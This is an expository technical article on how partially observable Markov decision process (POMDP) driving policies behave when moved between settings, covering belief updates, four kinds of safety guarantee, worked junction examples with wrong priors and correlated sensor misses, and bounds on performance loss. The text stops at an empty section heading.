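# Transferring POMDP driving policies between settings, and what happens to their safety guarantees

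## Driving with hidden information, and what is carried over in a transfer

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which actions change a hidden state and the decision-maker receives only noisy or partial observations of it. The model dates from the early 1960s. Roboticists have since applied it to navigation, grasping, target search and automated driving, as Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) describe in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. Driving fits the model well because a car's sensors never capture the full state of the road. They measure positions and speeds with some error, cannot see through buildings or parked lorries, and cannot measure what another driver is about to do.

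Engineers usually develop a driving policy, the rule that chooses the car's actions, in a different setting from the one where the car will use it. They may train it in a simulator, at a handful of junctions, in one city or on one model of vehicle, and then move it to the new setting, which is called a transfer. If someone has proved or measured that the policy is safe in the original setting, a transfer raises the question of how much of that result still holds in the new one.

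### The parts of the model

A POMDP is a list of eight items, $\langle S, A, O, T, Z, R, \gamma, b_0\rangle$. The doctoral thesis *Dynamic Decision-making in Continuous Partially Observable Domains* (Brechtel, Karlsruhe, 2015) works out all eight for situations such as a car turning at a junction without traffic lights, where a house on the corner blocks the view into the side road. Later planners mostly vary the same scheme.

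- States, $S$. A state describes the scene fully enough that the next state depends only on this one and on the action taken. Brechtel's states hold the position, heading and speed of every road user, plus a terminal state that the process enters after a crash or on arrival and never leaves. Houses and lanes belong to a fixed map. Other models add quantities that no sensor can measure. Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, gave each of the other drivers a hidden behaviour with two possible values, constant speed or constant acceleration. In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) even the existence of a pedestrian behind an obstacle is uncertain, along with the pedestrian's movements and intentions.
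- Actions, $A$. Bouton and colleagues let the car choose among four accelerations along a fixed path, from hard braking at −4 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s². Steering can enter too, in the form of whole manoeuvres such as a lane change.
- Observations, $O$. These are all the readings the sensors could return. For each road user Brechtel allows either a measured position, heading and speed or a special reading, "invisible".
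- Transition model, $T(s' \mid s,a)$. This gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Most of it concerns other people, and Brechtel considers it the most complex part of the model for that reason. A version that extrapolates every vehicle at constant speed will send a car off a traffic circle and across the grass. A version that adds lanes but leaves out interaction will predict collisions that a real driver would brake to avoid.
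- Observation model, $Z(o \mid s')$. This gives the probability of each reading $o$ in the true state $s'$. If the straight line from the car to another vehicle passes through the house, Brechtel's model returns "invisible" with probability one; otherwise it returns the true values plus a normally distributed error.
- Reward, $R(s,a)$. A crash brings a large penalty and reaching the far side of the junction a gain. Smaller terms cover progress, traffic rules and comfort.
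- Discount, $\gamma$. This number between 0 and 1 makes a reward count for less the later it comes.
- Initial belief, $b_0$. This is the probability of each state before the first observation, including the chance that a car is already approaching behind the house.

The observation model $Z$ is easy to write down for a list of tracked vehicles but very hard for raw images. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) uses the example of a car that must read a traffic light with its camera and detect an ambulance by sound. A complete $Z$ would need a probability for every picture the camera could take of that light, including pictures with rain, glare or objects blocking the view.

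The usual aim is a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$V^{\pi}(b_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Both the transition model and the observation model sit inside that expectation, because they determine which states and readings the policy will meet.

### The belief and how it changes

Since the car cannot know the state, it keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything observed and done so far. After action $a$ and reading $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

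$$b'(s')=\frac{Z(o\mid s')\;\sum_{s\in S}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

The belief update first computes how probable each new state $s'$ is by applying the transition model to every state the scene might have been in, weighted by the old belief. It then multiplies the result by the probability of the actual reading if $s'$ were true. Finally, it divides by the overall probability of the reading so that the new probabilities add up to one.

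At the junction, the reading "invisible" is also informative. Each second that no car comes round the corner makes it less likely that a fast one was just behind it. Meanwhile, the transition model $T$ keeps adding some probability that a new car has entered the side road. How quickly the estimated probability that the road is clear should rise depends on how fast and how frequent the local traffic is, and $T$ contains assumptions about both.

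The filter is the rule that carries out this update. Bouton and colleagues used two Kalman filters, which are standard estimators for motion with normally distributed errors. One filter assumed that the other driver kept a constant speed, the second assumed a constant acceleration, and the readings shifted probability between them. More recent planners often take part of the belief from a trained network. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws the possible future paths of surrounding vehicles from a learned trajectory predictor, whose training data then replace a handwritten transition model.

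*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) restates the standard result that, for a large class of problems, an optimal policy needs only the current belief, not the full history of readings and actions. This result applies to the belief computed with the true models. If $T$ or $Z$ is wrong, the same calculation still produces valid probabilities, but they no longer summarise the evidence correctly.

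### Three forms of policy

The most direct form of policy is a function from beliefs to actions, $a=\pi(b)$, with a separate filter supplying the belief. A planner may compute this function in advance, or it may work out an action only for the car's current belief. Bouton and colleagues' planner did the latter every quarter of a second.

A finite-state controller uses a fixed number of memory nodes instead of an explicit belief. Each node has an action attached, and each new observation moves the controller from one node to another. At the junction, one node might mean "wait, nothing seen yet" and another "edge forward, clear for some time". The designers use $T$ and $Z$ to choose the nodes and the moves between them, but the running controller contains neither model.

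Neural networks with memory are now common. Some are recurrent networks, which carry internal values from one time step to the next, and others receive a window of recent observations. In *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, Kamran (2024) gave a network the last five observations to handle junctions where the view is blocked. Kamran also describes two merging scenes that look identical at one moment, but in one the driver on the main road is about to slow down and open a gap, and in the other the driver will keep going. A network needs observations from the preceding seconds to tell the two scenes apart.

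Memory helps a driving policy account for hidden objects as well as intentions. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) compares two networks that plan directly from sensor data, SparseDrive and the paper's own network, also called BeyondSight, in a scene where one vehicle completely hid another. SparseDrive dropped the hidden vehicle once it was out of sight and planned a path across its future course. BeyondSight, which keeps a running hypothesis about the hidden vehicle, left more clearance. One illustrative scene is little evidence of how often this difference matters.

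These forms differ in whether the filter is separate from the policy, which is important for transfer. If the policy is a function of the belief, engineers can replace the old filter with one built for the new place. A controller or a memory network combines the filter and the policy, and an assumption about how drivers behave may be spread over thousands of weights.

### Why planners approximate

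Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, note that computing an optimal POMDP policy over an unlimited future is undecidable in general, even when the entire model is known. This means that no program can be guaranteed to finish with the right answer on every instance, however long it runs. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains the intuition that even a finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions over it, and that a search may have to go through infinitely many plans before it can tell whether a solution exists.

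Discounting reduces this difficulty because distant rewards count for so little that a planner can stop at a finite horizon with a known error. Lauri and colleagues show that if one more step of lookahead changes the optimal value by at most $\epsilon$ at any belief, the finite-horizon value lies within $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the infinite-horizon one. In principle, a planner can therefore get as close to the optimum as desired, but in practice this requires too much computation, because the number of possible histories is multiplied by $|A|\times|O|$ at every step. In a small cruise-control example from Brechtel, ten distance values and ten speed values for the car ahead make 100 states, and a grid with ten levels for the probability of each state would have $10^{100}$ points.

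Driving planners therefore rely on approximations:

- Point-based value iteration computes values at a selected set of beliefs and extends them to the rest.
- Online tree search simulates possible futures from the current belief, takes the best first action and then starts again.
- QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action.
- Policy search fixes the form of the policy, for instance a controller with twenty nodes, and adjusts its parameters.
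- Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, often without any explicit model.

QMDP is fast, but it assumes that everything will be known a moment from now, so it gives a car no reason to creep forward at a junction where the view is blocked. Jin and colleagues accept that limitation for the sake of speed. Their planner searches more than 10,000 possible futures and responds within 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It builds search trees between 227 and 1,073 times faster than an earlier serial planner.

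### What a transfer moves

The source setting is the POMDP in which a policy was made, and the target setting is the one in which the car uses it. A transfer means using something made for the source setting in the target setting. The two settings can differ in any of the eight items, though some transfers typically change certain items more than others.

| Move | What usually changes |
|---|---|
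| Simulator to road | Behaviour of other road users ($T$); sensor errors ($Z$) |
| Junction to junction | Routes and right of way ($T$); what blocks the view ($Z$); expected traffic ($b_0$) |
| City to city | Driving habits ($T$); traffic rules ($R$); weather and street layout ($Z$) |
| Vehicle to vehicle | Braking and steering response ($T$); sensor positions ($Z$), sometimes the kind of reading itself ($O$) |

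Some of these differences make a policy perform worse, and others stop it from running at all. *Reward as Observation* (2026) considers two settings with the same states, actions, transitions and rewards but different observation spaces. A network built for one observation space cannot accept inputs of a different size and structure, and without some assumption that links the two spaces, a new policy has to be trained from scratch. Even when the old policy does run, good performance in the source setting is weak evidence of good performance in the target. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) reports that a policy optimised for one member of a family of POMDPs performed excellently on that member but generally poorly on the others.

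Engineers can carry over other components besides the policy. They may keep the transition model and plan again with it, which makes sense if the same drivers use a junction with a different shape. They may keep the filter, for example a tracker that already works well with the same sensors. Or they may keep a shield, a component that restricts the policy to actions after which safety can still be ensured under a stated model.

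When the policy itself is transferred, the result depends heavily on which filter is used with it. In a transfer with a corrected filter, the old policy receives beliefs computed with the target setting's models. In a transfer with the old filter, both the policy and the belief updates still use the source setting's models. Demirci and colleagues analyse the two cases separately because, with the old filter, modelling error affects both the policy, which is tuned to the wrong setting, and the beliefs it acts on. The old filter is often the only one available, because correcting it requires the target's transition and observation models, which a team that has just arrived in a new city may not have.

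Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in the target setting without further training there. Lecerf, Yemdji-Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) tested this in *Safer autonomous driving in a stochastic, partially-observable environment by hierarchical contingency planning*. They prepared a policy for sudden changes in the belief about other vehicles, then ran it under traffic dynamics absent from its training. The alternative is to continue training in the target setting, which can correct a bad match but requires data from a setting where the policy is not yet reliable.

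When a system has separate parts, a transfer can be zero-shot for some of them and not others. Kamran considers a policy that has learned to recognise cooperative drivers from one country's data and is then used in another country, where drivers signal cooperation differently. Kamran proposes keeping the policy unchanged and updating only the component that estimates intentions, so only the policy transfers zero-shot.

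### Four kinds of safety guarantee

"Safe" can mean several things in this literature, and they do not survive a transfer equally well.

An expected-cost limit requires the average accumulated cost of unsafe events to stay below a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

Here $c$ is a cost kept separate from the reward, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Kamran instead trained junction policies whose only protection was a collision penalty inside the reward. When the penalty was raised from 0.10 to 0.20, the policies became safer but much slower, and even the most heavily penalised one still had some collisions, although some of the training runs had not fully converged. With a separate budget, the designer at least specifies what level of harm is acceptable. But the budget limits only the average cost, so many harmless trips can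 offset a few very bad ones.

A limit on collision probability over a fixed time concerns the chance that anything goes wrong within a window. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, require for a blocked junction that

$$\Pr\big(\text{distance to every pedestrian}\ge d_{\min}\ \text{at all steps } k,\dots,k+T_h\big)>1-\epsilon,$$

where $T_h$ is the length of the window and $\epsilon$ the tolerated risk. To estimate this probability they simulate many approaches to the junction with randomly appearing pedestrians and count the share without a collision. They then restrict the car's acceleration so that the estimate stays above the threshold. The limit applies to each window separately. A car that satisfies it all day passes through a great many windows, and the risk over the day can be far larger than $\epsilon$.

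Avoidance with probability one is stricter because the policy must never reach a bad state, however long it runs. Carr and colleagues write this as $\mathcal{M}(\pi)\models\varphi$, meaning that policy $\pi$ in POMDP $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies the requirement $\varphi$. Computing such a policy is easier than computing an optimal one. The problem is decidable because the answer depends only on which events are possible, not on how probable they are, but solving it can still take a great deal of computation in the worst case.

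Such a policy may not exist. Wang and colleagues point out that a car at a junction where its view is blocked might have to wait until it can see the entire hidden area, which may never happen. Brechtel describes a related problem on a motorway ramp. A planner that treats every position another vehicle could reach as occupied will rule out merging, whereas human drivers know that they will be able to see the traffic once they are on the ramp. A guarantee with probability one therefore often depends on assumptions, such as a top speed for unseen vehicles, and it fails if someone drives faster.

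Tests can support a statistical claim without a proof about the model. Bouton and colleagues ran their planner a thousand times for each turn. All the right turns succeeded, while the left turns had a success rate of 99.0 per cent and a collision rate of 0.2 per cent. Even with no failures in a thousand independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests also involved a small transfer, because the planner assumed simple motion with normally distributed errors, while the simulator moved its vehicles by a different rule in which drivers react to one another. The team introduced this mismatch deliberately to see how the planner would cope with the kind of error it would meet on a real road.

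All four are statements about a policy and a model together. Carr and colleagues' formula has both $\mathcal{M}$ and $\pi$ on its left side. Wang and colleagues' probability depends on how their simulated pedestrians behave, and an expected cost depends on $T$ and $Z$ through the expectation. For a test result, the model is whatever produced the test cases, which for Bouton and colleagues was one simulator with one traffic density and one level of sensor noise. A policy can therefore lose its guarantee in a new setting even if none of its parameters change. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies how far the observation model can move before the value of a fixed policy may fall below a chosen threshold. Knowing that limit extends the guarantee from one model to a range of models, and the engineers then have to find out whether the target setting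 lies within that range.

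## How a new setting makes the car's belief wrong

A filter built for the source setting computes the wrong probabilities if the new setting has a different initial belief, transition model or observation model. If only the reward changes, the probabilities stay correct, but the policy chooses the wrong actions in response to them.

### What can change

- Initial belief, $b_0$. On a busier road, a vehicle is more often already approaching behind the corner house when the automated car arrives. A filter that starts from the quiet road's figure underestimates the danger before the sensors have returned anything.
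- Transition model, $T$. More aggressive drivers close gaps that drivers in the source city would leave open. A wet surface lengthens braking distances, so vehicles stop further along the road than the model predicts. Kamran reports that policies which use a few recent observations in place of the true state generalise poorly even to slightly different dynamics. Training on several noise levels and driving behaviours did not make them robust to a new driving style.
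- Observation model, $Z$. In fog a detector misses more vehicles, and a different camera has its own blind spots and distance errors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) separates missed objects, phantom objects, wrong classes and wrong measurements such as position. Their frequency depends on where the object is in the sensor's field and on conditions such as fog density and light. A single miss rate is therefore an average over conditions, and a new city may have a different mix of them.
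- Reward, $R$. If the side road is a cycle route, a collision there is likely to do more harm than a slow one between two cars. The belief can be exactly right and the car will still accept too much risk, because its threshold for going reflects the old penalty.
- State, action and observation spaces, $S$, $A$ and $O$. Scooters that ride against the traffic may be missing from the source's states. A van with a trailer may lack the hardest braking action, and a radar returns readings that a camera-only filter cannot process. Engineers will usually notice a missing action or an unreadable input at once. A missing state is harder to notice, because the filter keeps running and spreads all the probability over the states it does have.

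### Why partial observability makes a wrong model worse

Even if the car could observe the full state, a wrong transition model would make its plans wrong. For example, it might predict that another driver will brake when that driver won't. But the next observation would show where the driver was, and the car would choose its next action from that true position. Under partial observability, the car never observes the true position and uses the same faulty models to estimate it, so the error affects both the policy and the belief the policy acts on.

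### A worked example at the junction

Suppose that a car waits at the junction where a house blocks the view. A vehicle may be hidden in the side road, and if it is there it stays there during the wait. Each look with the sensors either shows the vehicle or comes back clear. There are no false alarms, so a single sighting settles the matter. Let $p$ be the prior probability of a hidden vehicle and $m$ the probability that a look misses it. If the misses are independent, the belief after $n$ clear looks is

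$$b_n=\frac{p\,m^n}{p\,m^n+(1-p)}.$$

In the source setting, $p=0.10$ and $m=0.10$, and under the policy the car goes when its belief is below 0.5 per cent. One clear look lowers the belief to 1.1 per cent, which is still too high. A second lowers it to 0.11 per cent, and the car goes.

The target setting is a busier junction in fog, with $p=0.30$ and $m=0.40$. The old filter still computes 0.11 per cent after two clear looks, so the car still goes. The true probability is

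$$\frac{0.30\times 0.40^2}{0.30\times 0.40^2+0.70}=\frac{0.048}{0.748}\approx 6.4\%,$$

which is nearly 13 times the policy's limit. Over all approaches, including those where the sensors do spot the vehicle, the car now pulls out in front of a hidden vehicle 4.8 per cent of the time. In the source setting the figure was 0.1 per cent.

With a corrected filter, the belief falls more slowly, from 14.6 per cent after one clear look to 6.4, 2.7, 1.1 and then 0.44 per cent. The same policy therefore waits for five looks, three more than with the uncorrected filter, and stays within its limit of 0.5 per cent.

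Correcting only one of the two numbers gives very different results depending on which one it is.

| What the filter assumes | Clear looks before going | Filter's belief | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prior, old miss rate | 2 | 0.11% | 6.4% |
| New prior, old miss rate | 2 | 0.43% | 6.4% |
| Old prior, new miss rate | 4 | 0.28% | 1.1% |
| New prior, new miss rate | 5 | 0.44% | 0.44% |

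The difference comes from how each error changes the car's estimate of the odds of a hidden vehicle. The wrong prior makes the odds too low by a factor of about 3.9, however many times the car looks, but the wrong miss rate lowers them by a further factor of four with each look, or sixteen after two looks.

The engineers cannot tell light traffic with good sensors from heavier traffic with poor ones by the rate of first sightings alone. The first look reveals a vehicle on 9 per cent of approaches in the source setting and on 18 per cent in the target, so they could notice that change. But a junction with a prior of 0.15 and a miss rate of 0.40 would also produce 9 per cent, and there the true probability that a vehicle is present after two clear looks is 2.7 per cent.

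### When all the looks miss for the same reason

So far each look has had an independent chance of finding the vehicle. Now suppose a parked truck causes the misses. When a vehicle is there, the truck hides it from every look 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise every look shows it. The miss rate of a single look is still 0.40, but a second look always gives the same result as the first. After one clear look, the true probability that a vehicle is there is $0.12/0.82$, or 14.6 per cent, and further looks don't change it.

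A filter that has the correct prior and miss rate but wrongly assumes that misses are independent lets the car go after five looks, at a belief of 0.44 per cent. The car then faces more than twice the risk it faced with the old filter when both numbers were wrong but the misses were independent. A wrong independence assumption can therefore do more harm than a wrong prior or miss rate. Waiting longer does not help, because the filter's confidence grows while the evidence stays the same. The car has to change its view, for instance by creeping forward.

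Even much weaker correlation between misses can make the car's belief unsafe to act on. Suppose the truck hides only one in twenty of the vehicles present, and the other misses are independent, with the overall miss rate still at 0.40. The true probability that a vehicle is there then never falls below 2.1 per cent, however many clear looks the car takes. Once a lasting obstruction hides more than about 1.2 per cent of the vehicles, no number of clear looks from the same spot can bring that probability low enough to justify going, given the policy's limit.

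Real detectors can miss the same object several times in a row. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows a lidar detector losing a distant car for three time steps before finding it again, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. The paper starts with a probability of 0.999 that the car exists and a miss rate of 0.05. If misses are independent, three in a row reduce the probability that the car exists to 0.11. If misses tend to persist, with a half-life of one time step, that probability is still 0.875.

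One remedy is to give each tracked object a hidden yes-or-no variable, "detectable", which changes slowly and sets the detection probability to zero when its value is no. The correlation between successive misses then becomes part of the state, and the ordinary belief update handles it. On ten recorded driving scenes, this raised a standard tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. The tracker already accounted for blocked lines of sight, which may have left few unexplained misses for the new variable to account for.

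Runs of missed detections matter because trackers tolerate isolated ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a tracker that drops a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The probability of fourteen misses in a row is $10^{-14}$ if misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.10, but it is 0.10 if one lasting cause produces them all. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception components, therefore bounds the probability of dangerous sequences of errors. The formula that links single-frame errors to sequences can vary with conditions such as rain or snow, so a formula that holds in a dry city may fail in a wet one even if the single-frame error rates are known.

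A planner usually gets no sign that the detector has missed something. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a lidar detector on a 50-by-11-metre corridor ahead of the car. In 15.25 per cent of the test frames, it missed at least one road user or placed one more than three metres from its true position. They trained a monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activity. When set to catch 95 per cent of them, the best version also raised false alarms on 76 per cent of the good frames. The monitor predicted failures 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, which Yatbaz and colleagues say may be partly because errors persist.

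Adding a second sensor or a second network helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on the same image-recognition tasks with different data, architectures and starting weights. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. The images came from small academic test sets, so the figure may not carry over to driving. If it did, two detectors that each miss 10 per cent of vehicles would both miss a given vehicle with probability $0.10^2+0.60\times0.10\times0.90=0.064$, compared with 0.01 under independence. If the two looks in the source setting had been correlated to this degree, the belief after them should have been 0.7 per cent, and the policy should not have gone even in that setting.

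Using different types of sensor helps in some conditions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that low sun can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. The paper's taxonomy also lists faults that this redundancy doesn't protect against. Frozen or delayed frames corrupt the data before the software combines it, and a calibration fault shifts measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Calibration is a concern when engineers move a system to another vehicle and remount the sensors.

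Correlated misses also limit what a robustness margin on the observation model can cover. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* distinguishes deviations that stay fixed over time from those that change. Behind the truck, the chance of a miss is 0.40 on the first look and 1 on every look after a miss, so a margin would have to allow for a miss rate that changes over time and can reach 1.

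### When later observations correct a wrong prior

If only the prior is wrong, later readings may correct the car's belief. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) describes this as filter stability, meaning that a filter started from the wrong prior and one started from the true prior converge as readings accumulate. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, describe two mechanisms for this. The hidden state may depend little on its own past, as when traffic turns over so quickly that the situation a minute ago hardly matters, or the readings may contain enough information about the state to outweigh the prior.

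At the junction the hidden vehicle stays put, so only the readings can correct a wrong prior. Suppose two filters both use the correct miss rate of 0.40, but one has the old prior of 0.10 and the other has the true prior of 0.30. If misses are independent, their beliefs that there is a hidden vehicle are 4.3 and 14.6 per cent after one clear look, and 0.11 and 0.44 per cent after five. If the truck blocks the view, the beliefs stay at 4.3 and 14.6 per cent however many more times the car looks. Even with independent misses, the car may act before the error has faded. The filter with the old prior let the car go after four looks, when the true probability of a hidden vehicle was 1.1 per cent.

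Changes in the hidden state are not always enough to correct a filter's wrong prior. Mehta (2026), in *Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models*, proves that a wrong prior eventually stops affecting a filter with finitely many states and readings if the state mixes well or if the readings carry enough information about the state. The mixing result needs an extra condition on the observation model, and a counterexample by Kaijser shows that it can fail without one. The same problem arises if a vehicle on a roundabout with four numbered positions either stays where it is or moves to the next position each second, with equal probability, and an error-free sensor reports only whether the position number is odd or even. The readings reveal every move but cannot distinguish a start at position 1 from a start at position 3. A filter that begins with the wrong odds between those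 two keeps the wrong odds forever, even though the vehicle soon becomes equally likely to be at any of the four positions.

No amount of evidence can correct a prior that rules out something possible. The results require the assumed prior to give some probability to everything the true prior allows (its support must include the true prior's support). If the filter starts with probability zero for a scooter coming the wrong way, and its transition model never introduces one, Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by each new likelihood, so the probability stays zero.

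For the speed of correction, McDonald and Yüksel use a coefficient $\delta$ that measures overlap. For the transition model, $\delta(T)$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. They define $\delta(Z)$ in the same way for the readings. If

$$(1-\delta(T))(2-\delta(Z))<1,$$

the expected distance between the two beliefs shrinks at least by that factor at every step. The 2 in the formula allows for the fact that a single reading can drive two beliefs apart. In one of their examples the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, rises on average from 0.15 to about 0.19 after one Bayesian update.

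In the foggy junction $\delta(Z)=0.40$, so the condition requires $\delta(T)$ above 0.375. That would hold if the chance that a hidden vehicle leaves between looks, plus the chance that a new one arrives, were more than 0.375 and at most 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails for a stationary vehicle, but the readings still correct the prior as long as the misses are independent.

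*Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) argues that enough mixing is common in very noisy or dynamic environments. Stability also matters for policies that use a short window of recent observations, which work well only if earlier events have little influence on the belief. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* explains that results for systems without control do not carry over directly, because actions may depend on the whole history. For example, a car may get readings that correct its prior if it creeps forward, but not if it stays behind the truck. *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPS* (2023) therefore defines a universal form of stability that must hold under every admissible policy, and uses filter stability to tighten the bound on the cost of a wrong prior.

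A cruder bound needs no stability at all. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, prove that a policy optimised for the wrong prior has an expected discounted cost at most

$$\frac{4\,d\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

above the optimum, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the priors and $c_{\max}$ the largest cost in one step. The priors at the two junctions have $d=0.20$. With $\gamma=0.95$ the bound is $16\,c_{\max}$, and no policy could cost more than $20\,c_{\max}$ in any case. The bound is safe but says little here. If the miss rate had stayed at 0.10, both priors would have led the car to go after two looks and the actual loss would have been zero.

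A small error in the prior can also cause a loss that does not shrink with the error. In one example from Kara and Yüksel, the hidden position is either ½ or 1, with equal probability, and the sensor reports only whether it is below ½. Under an assumed prior that moves the first position slightly below ½, the sensor can tell the two apart, so a policy built on that prior takes every reading of "not below" as position 1. Its expected squared error under the true prior is 1/8, twice the best achievable, and stays there as the shift shrinks towards zero. A car can make the same mistake at the edge of a house if its prior places another vehicle just inside the visible area when it is really just outside. If the probabilities of the readings change smoothly with position, as they do with normally distributed measurement error, the loss disappears as the assumed positions approach the true ones.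 Engineers can then also estimate the prior from a sample of observed vehicle positions and approach the optimum as the sample grows.

An error in the prior may not matter over a very long run. Demirci and colleagues show that such an error does not affect their bounds on average cost, under a condition that makes beliefs converge. This result offers little protection at a junction, where the car decides after a few observations and a crash ends the process. A wrong transition or observation model is also harder to recover from than a wrong prior, because the car uses the model again in every update. For finite-state models in continuous time, however, Demirci and colleagues cite a result that the filter's error stays small indefinitely if the errors in the model are small enough.

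## Bounds on lost performance and added collision risk

A policy should lose only a little performance when it runs in a setting slightly different from the one it was designed for. Demirci and colleagues prove explicit bounds on this loss, measured in expected cost, both when the filter is corrected for the new setting and when the old filter is kept. Bounding the added collision probability takes a different argument, which is shorter and needs fewer assumptions but requires the two settings to match extremely closely.

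### The belief as a state

The car does not know where a hidden vehicle is, but it does know its own belief. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* describes the standard conversion that follows from this: any POMDP becomes an ordinary, fully observed decision problem if the belief takes the place of the state. The cost of an action at a belief is its average cost over the possible states,

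$$\tilde c(b,a)=\sum_{s}c(s,a)\,b(s).$$

The next belief is random because the next reading is random. At the junction, for instance, one reading either raises a belief of 10 per cent to certainty or lowers it to 1.1 per cent. The transition and observation models determine the probability of each next belief, so two settings with different models have different belief processes. If those processes are close, theorems about fully observed problems bound how much performance a policy can lose when it moves from one setting to the other.

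Write $T$ and $Z$ for the target's models and $\hat T$ and $\hat Z$ for the source's. The mismatch in each is the largest total variation distance (TV) for any state and action:

$$d_T=\max_{s,a}\mathrm{TV}\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),\qquad d_Z=\max_{s}\mathrm{TV}\big(Z(\cdot\mid s),\hat Z(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Both distances lie between 0 and 1. Demirci and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, so the constants in front of them are twice as large here as in their paper.

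Their first theorem compares the two belief processes over a single step. Take any function $f$ that assigns a score to each belief, provided that its largest absolute value and its steepest slope add up to at most 1. From the same belief and action, the expected score of the next belief then differs between the settings by at most

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(b')]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}[f(b')]\big|\le 4\,(d_T+d_Z).$$

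The proof changes one model at a time. Replacing $Z$ with $\hat Z$ slightly changes the probability of each reading and the belief that results from it. The limit on the score's size bounds the effect of the first change, the limit on its slope bounds the effect of the second, and the two effects together contribute at most $4d_Z$. The same argument for the transition model gives a bound of $4d_T$.

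This theorem needs no assumptions about either setting. However, the two expected scores can never differ by more than 1, so its bound is informative only if $d_T+d_Z$ is below 0.25. At the foggy junction, $d_Z$ alone is 0.30, which exceeds this limit.

No theorem of this kind can improve on linear dependence on the mismatch. For example, suppose a yes-or-no sensor errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the target and $\hat\epsilon$ in the source, and the car initially considers the two possible states equally likely. After one reading, the distance between the two belief processes is exactly $|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon|$, which equals the mismatch $d_Z$.

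### Counting small displacements as small

Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the source model has a braking car stop at exactly 20.0 metres and the car really stops at 20.1, the distance is 1, the same as if it had stopped at 40. The Wasserstein distance measures the displacement instead. It is the smallest average distance between a draw $X$ from one distribution and a draw $Y$ from the other, over all ways of pairing the draws:

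$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{X\sim\mu,\;Y\sim\nu}\mathbb{E}\,|X-Y|.$$

For the braking car it is 0.1 metres.

Demirci and colleagues show that this distance can replace $d_T$ if the readings change gradually with the state. Let $\ell$ be the largest change in the distribution of readings, in total variation, per metre of change in the state. If $w_T$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the two transition models, the limit on the one-step difference becomes

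$$(4\ell+1)\,w_T+4\,d_Z.$$

This version matters for planners that divide the road into a grid. They compute a policy for a grid model and use it on a continuous road, which is itself a transfer. The total variation distance between a grid model and a smooth one is 1, however fine the grid. The Wasserstein distance is at most $(\theta+1)$ times the cell width, where $\theta$ is the factor by which one step of motion can stretch the gap between two states, so halving the cell width halves that part of the bound.

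The condition on the readings excludes some common driving models. In Brechtel's junction model, moving a vehicle a millimetre across a sight line can change the reading completely, so $\ell$ is infinite. Demirci and colleagues show the effect with the threshold sensor from the earlier example of a wrong prior. If the next position is 0 or ½ in the target, but 0 or just below ½ in the source, the gap between the models can shrink towards zero while the two belief processes stay ¼ apart.

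Wasserstein distance cannot replace $d_Z$ even with well-behaved sensors. In another of their counterexamples, the target's readings are uniform noise between 0 and 1. The source divides that interval into many thin slots and puts the readings in the even slots if the hidden state is 0 and in the odd slots if it is 1. Moving each reading by about a slot's width turns one model into the other, so the Wasserstein distance is small, yet the source's readings reveal the state perfectly. A simulator could have a similar flaw if a rounding artefact in its lidar data depended on whether a vehicle was hidden. On a real road, a filter built for that simulator would assign high confidence to whether a vehicle was hidden, based on digits that carry no information about it.

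### What the policy loses

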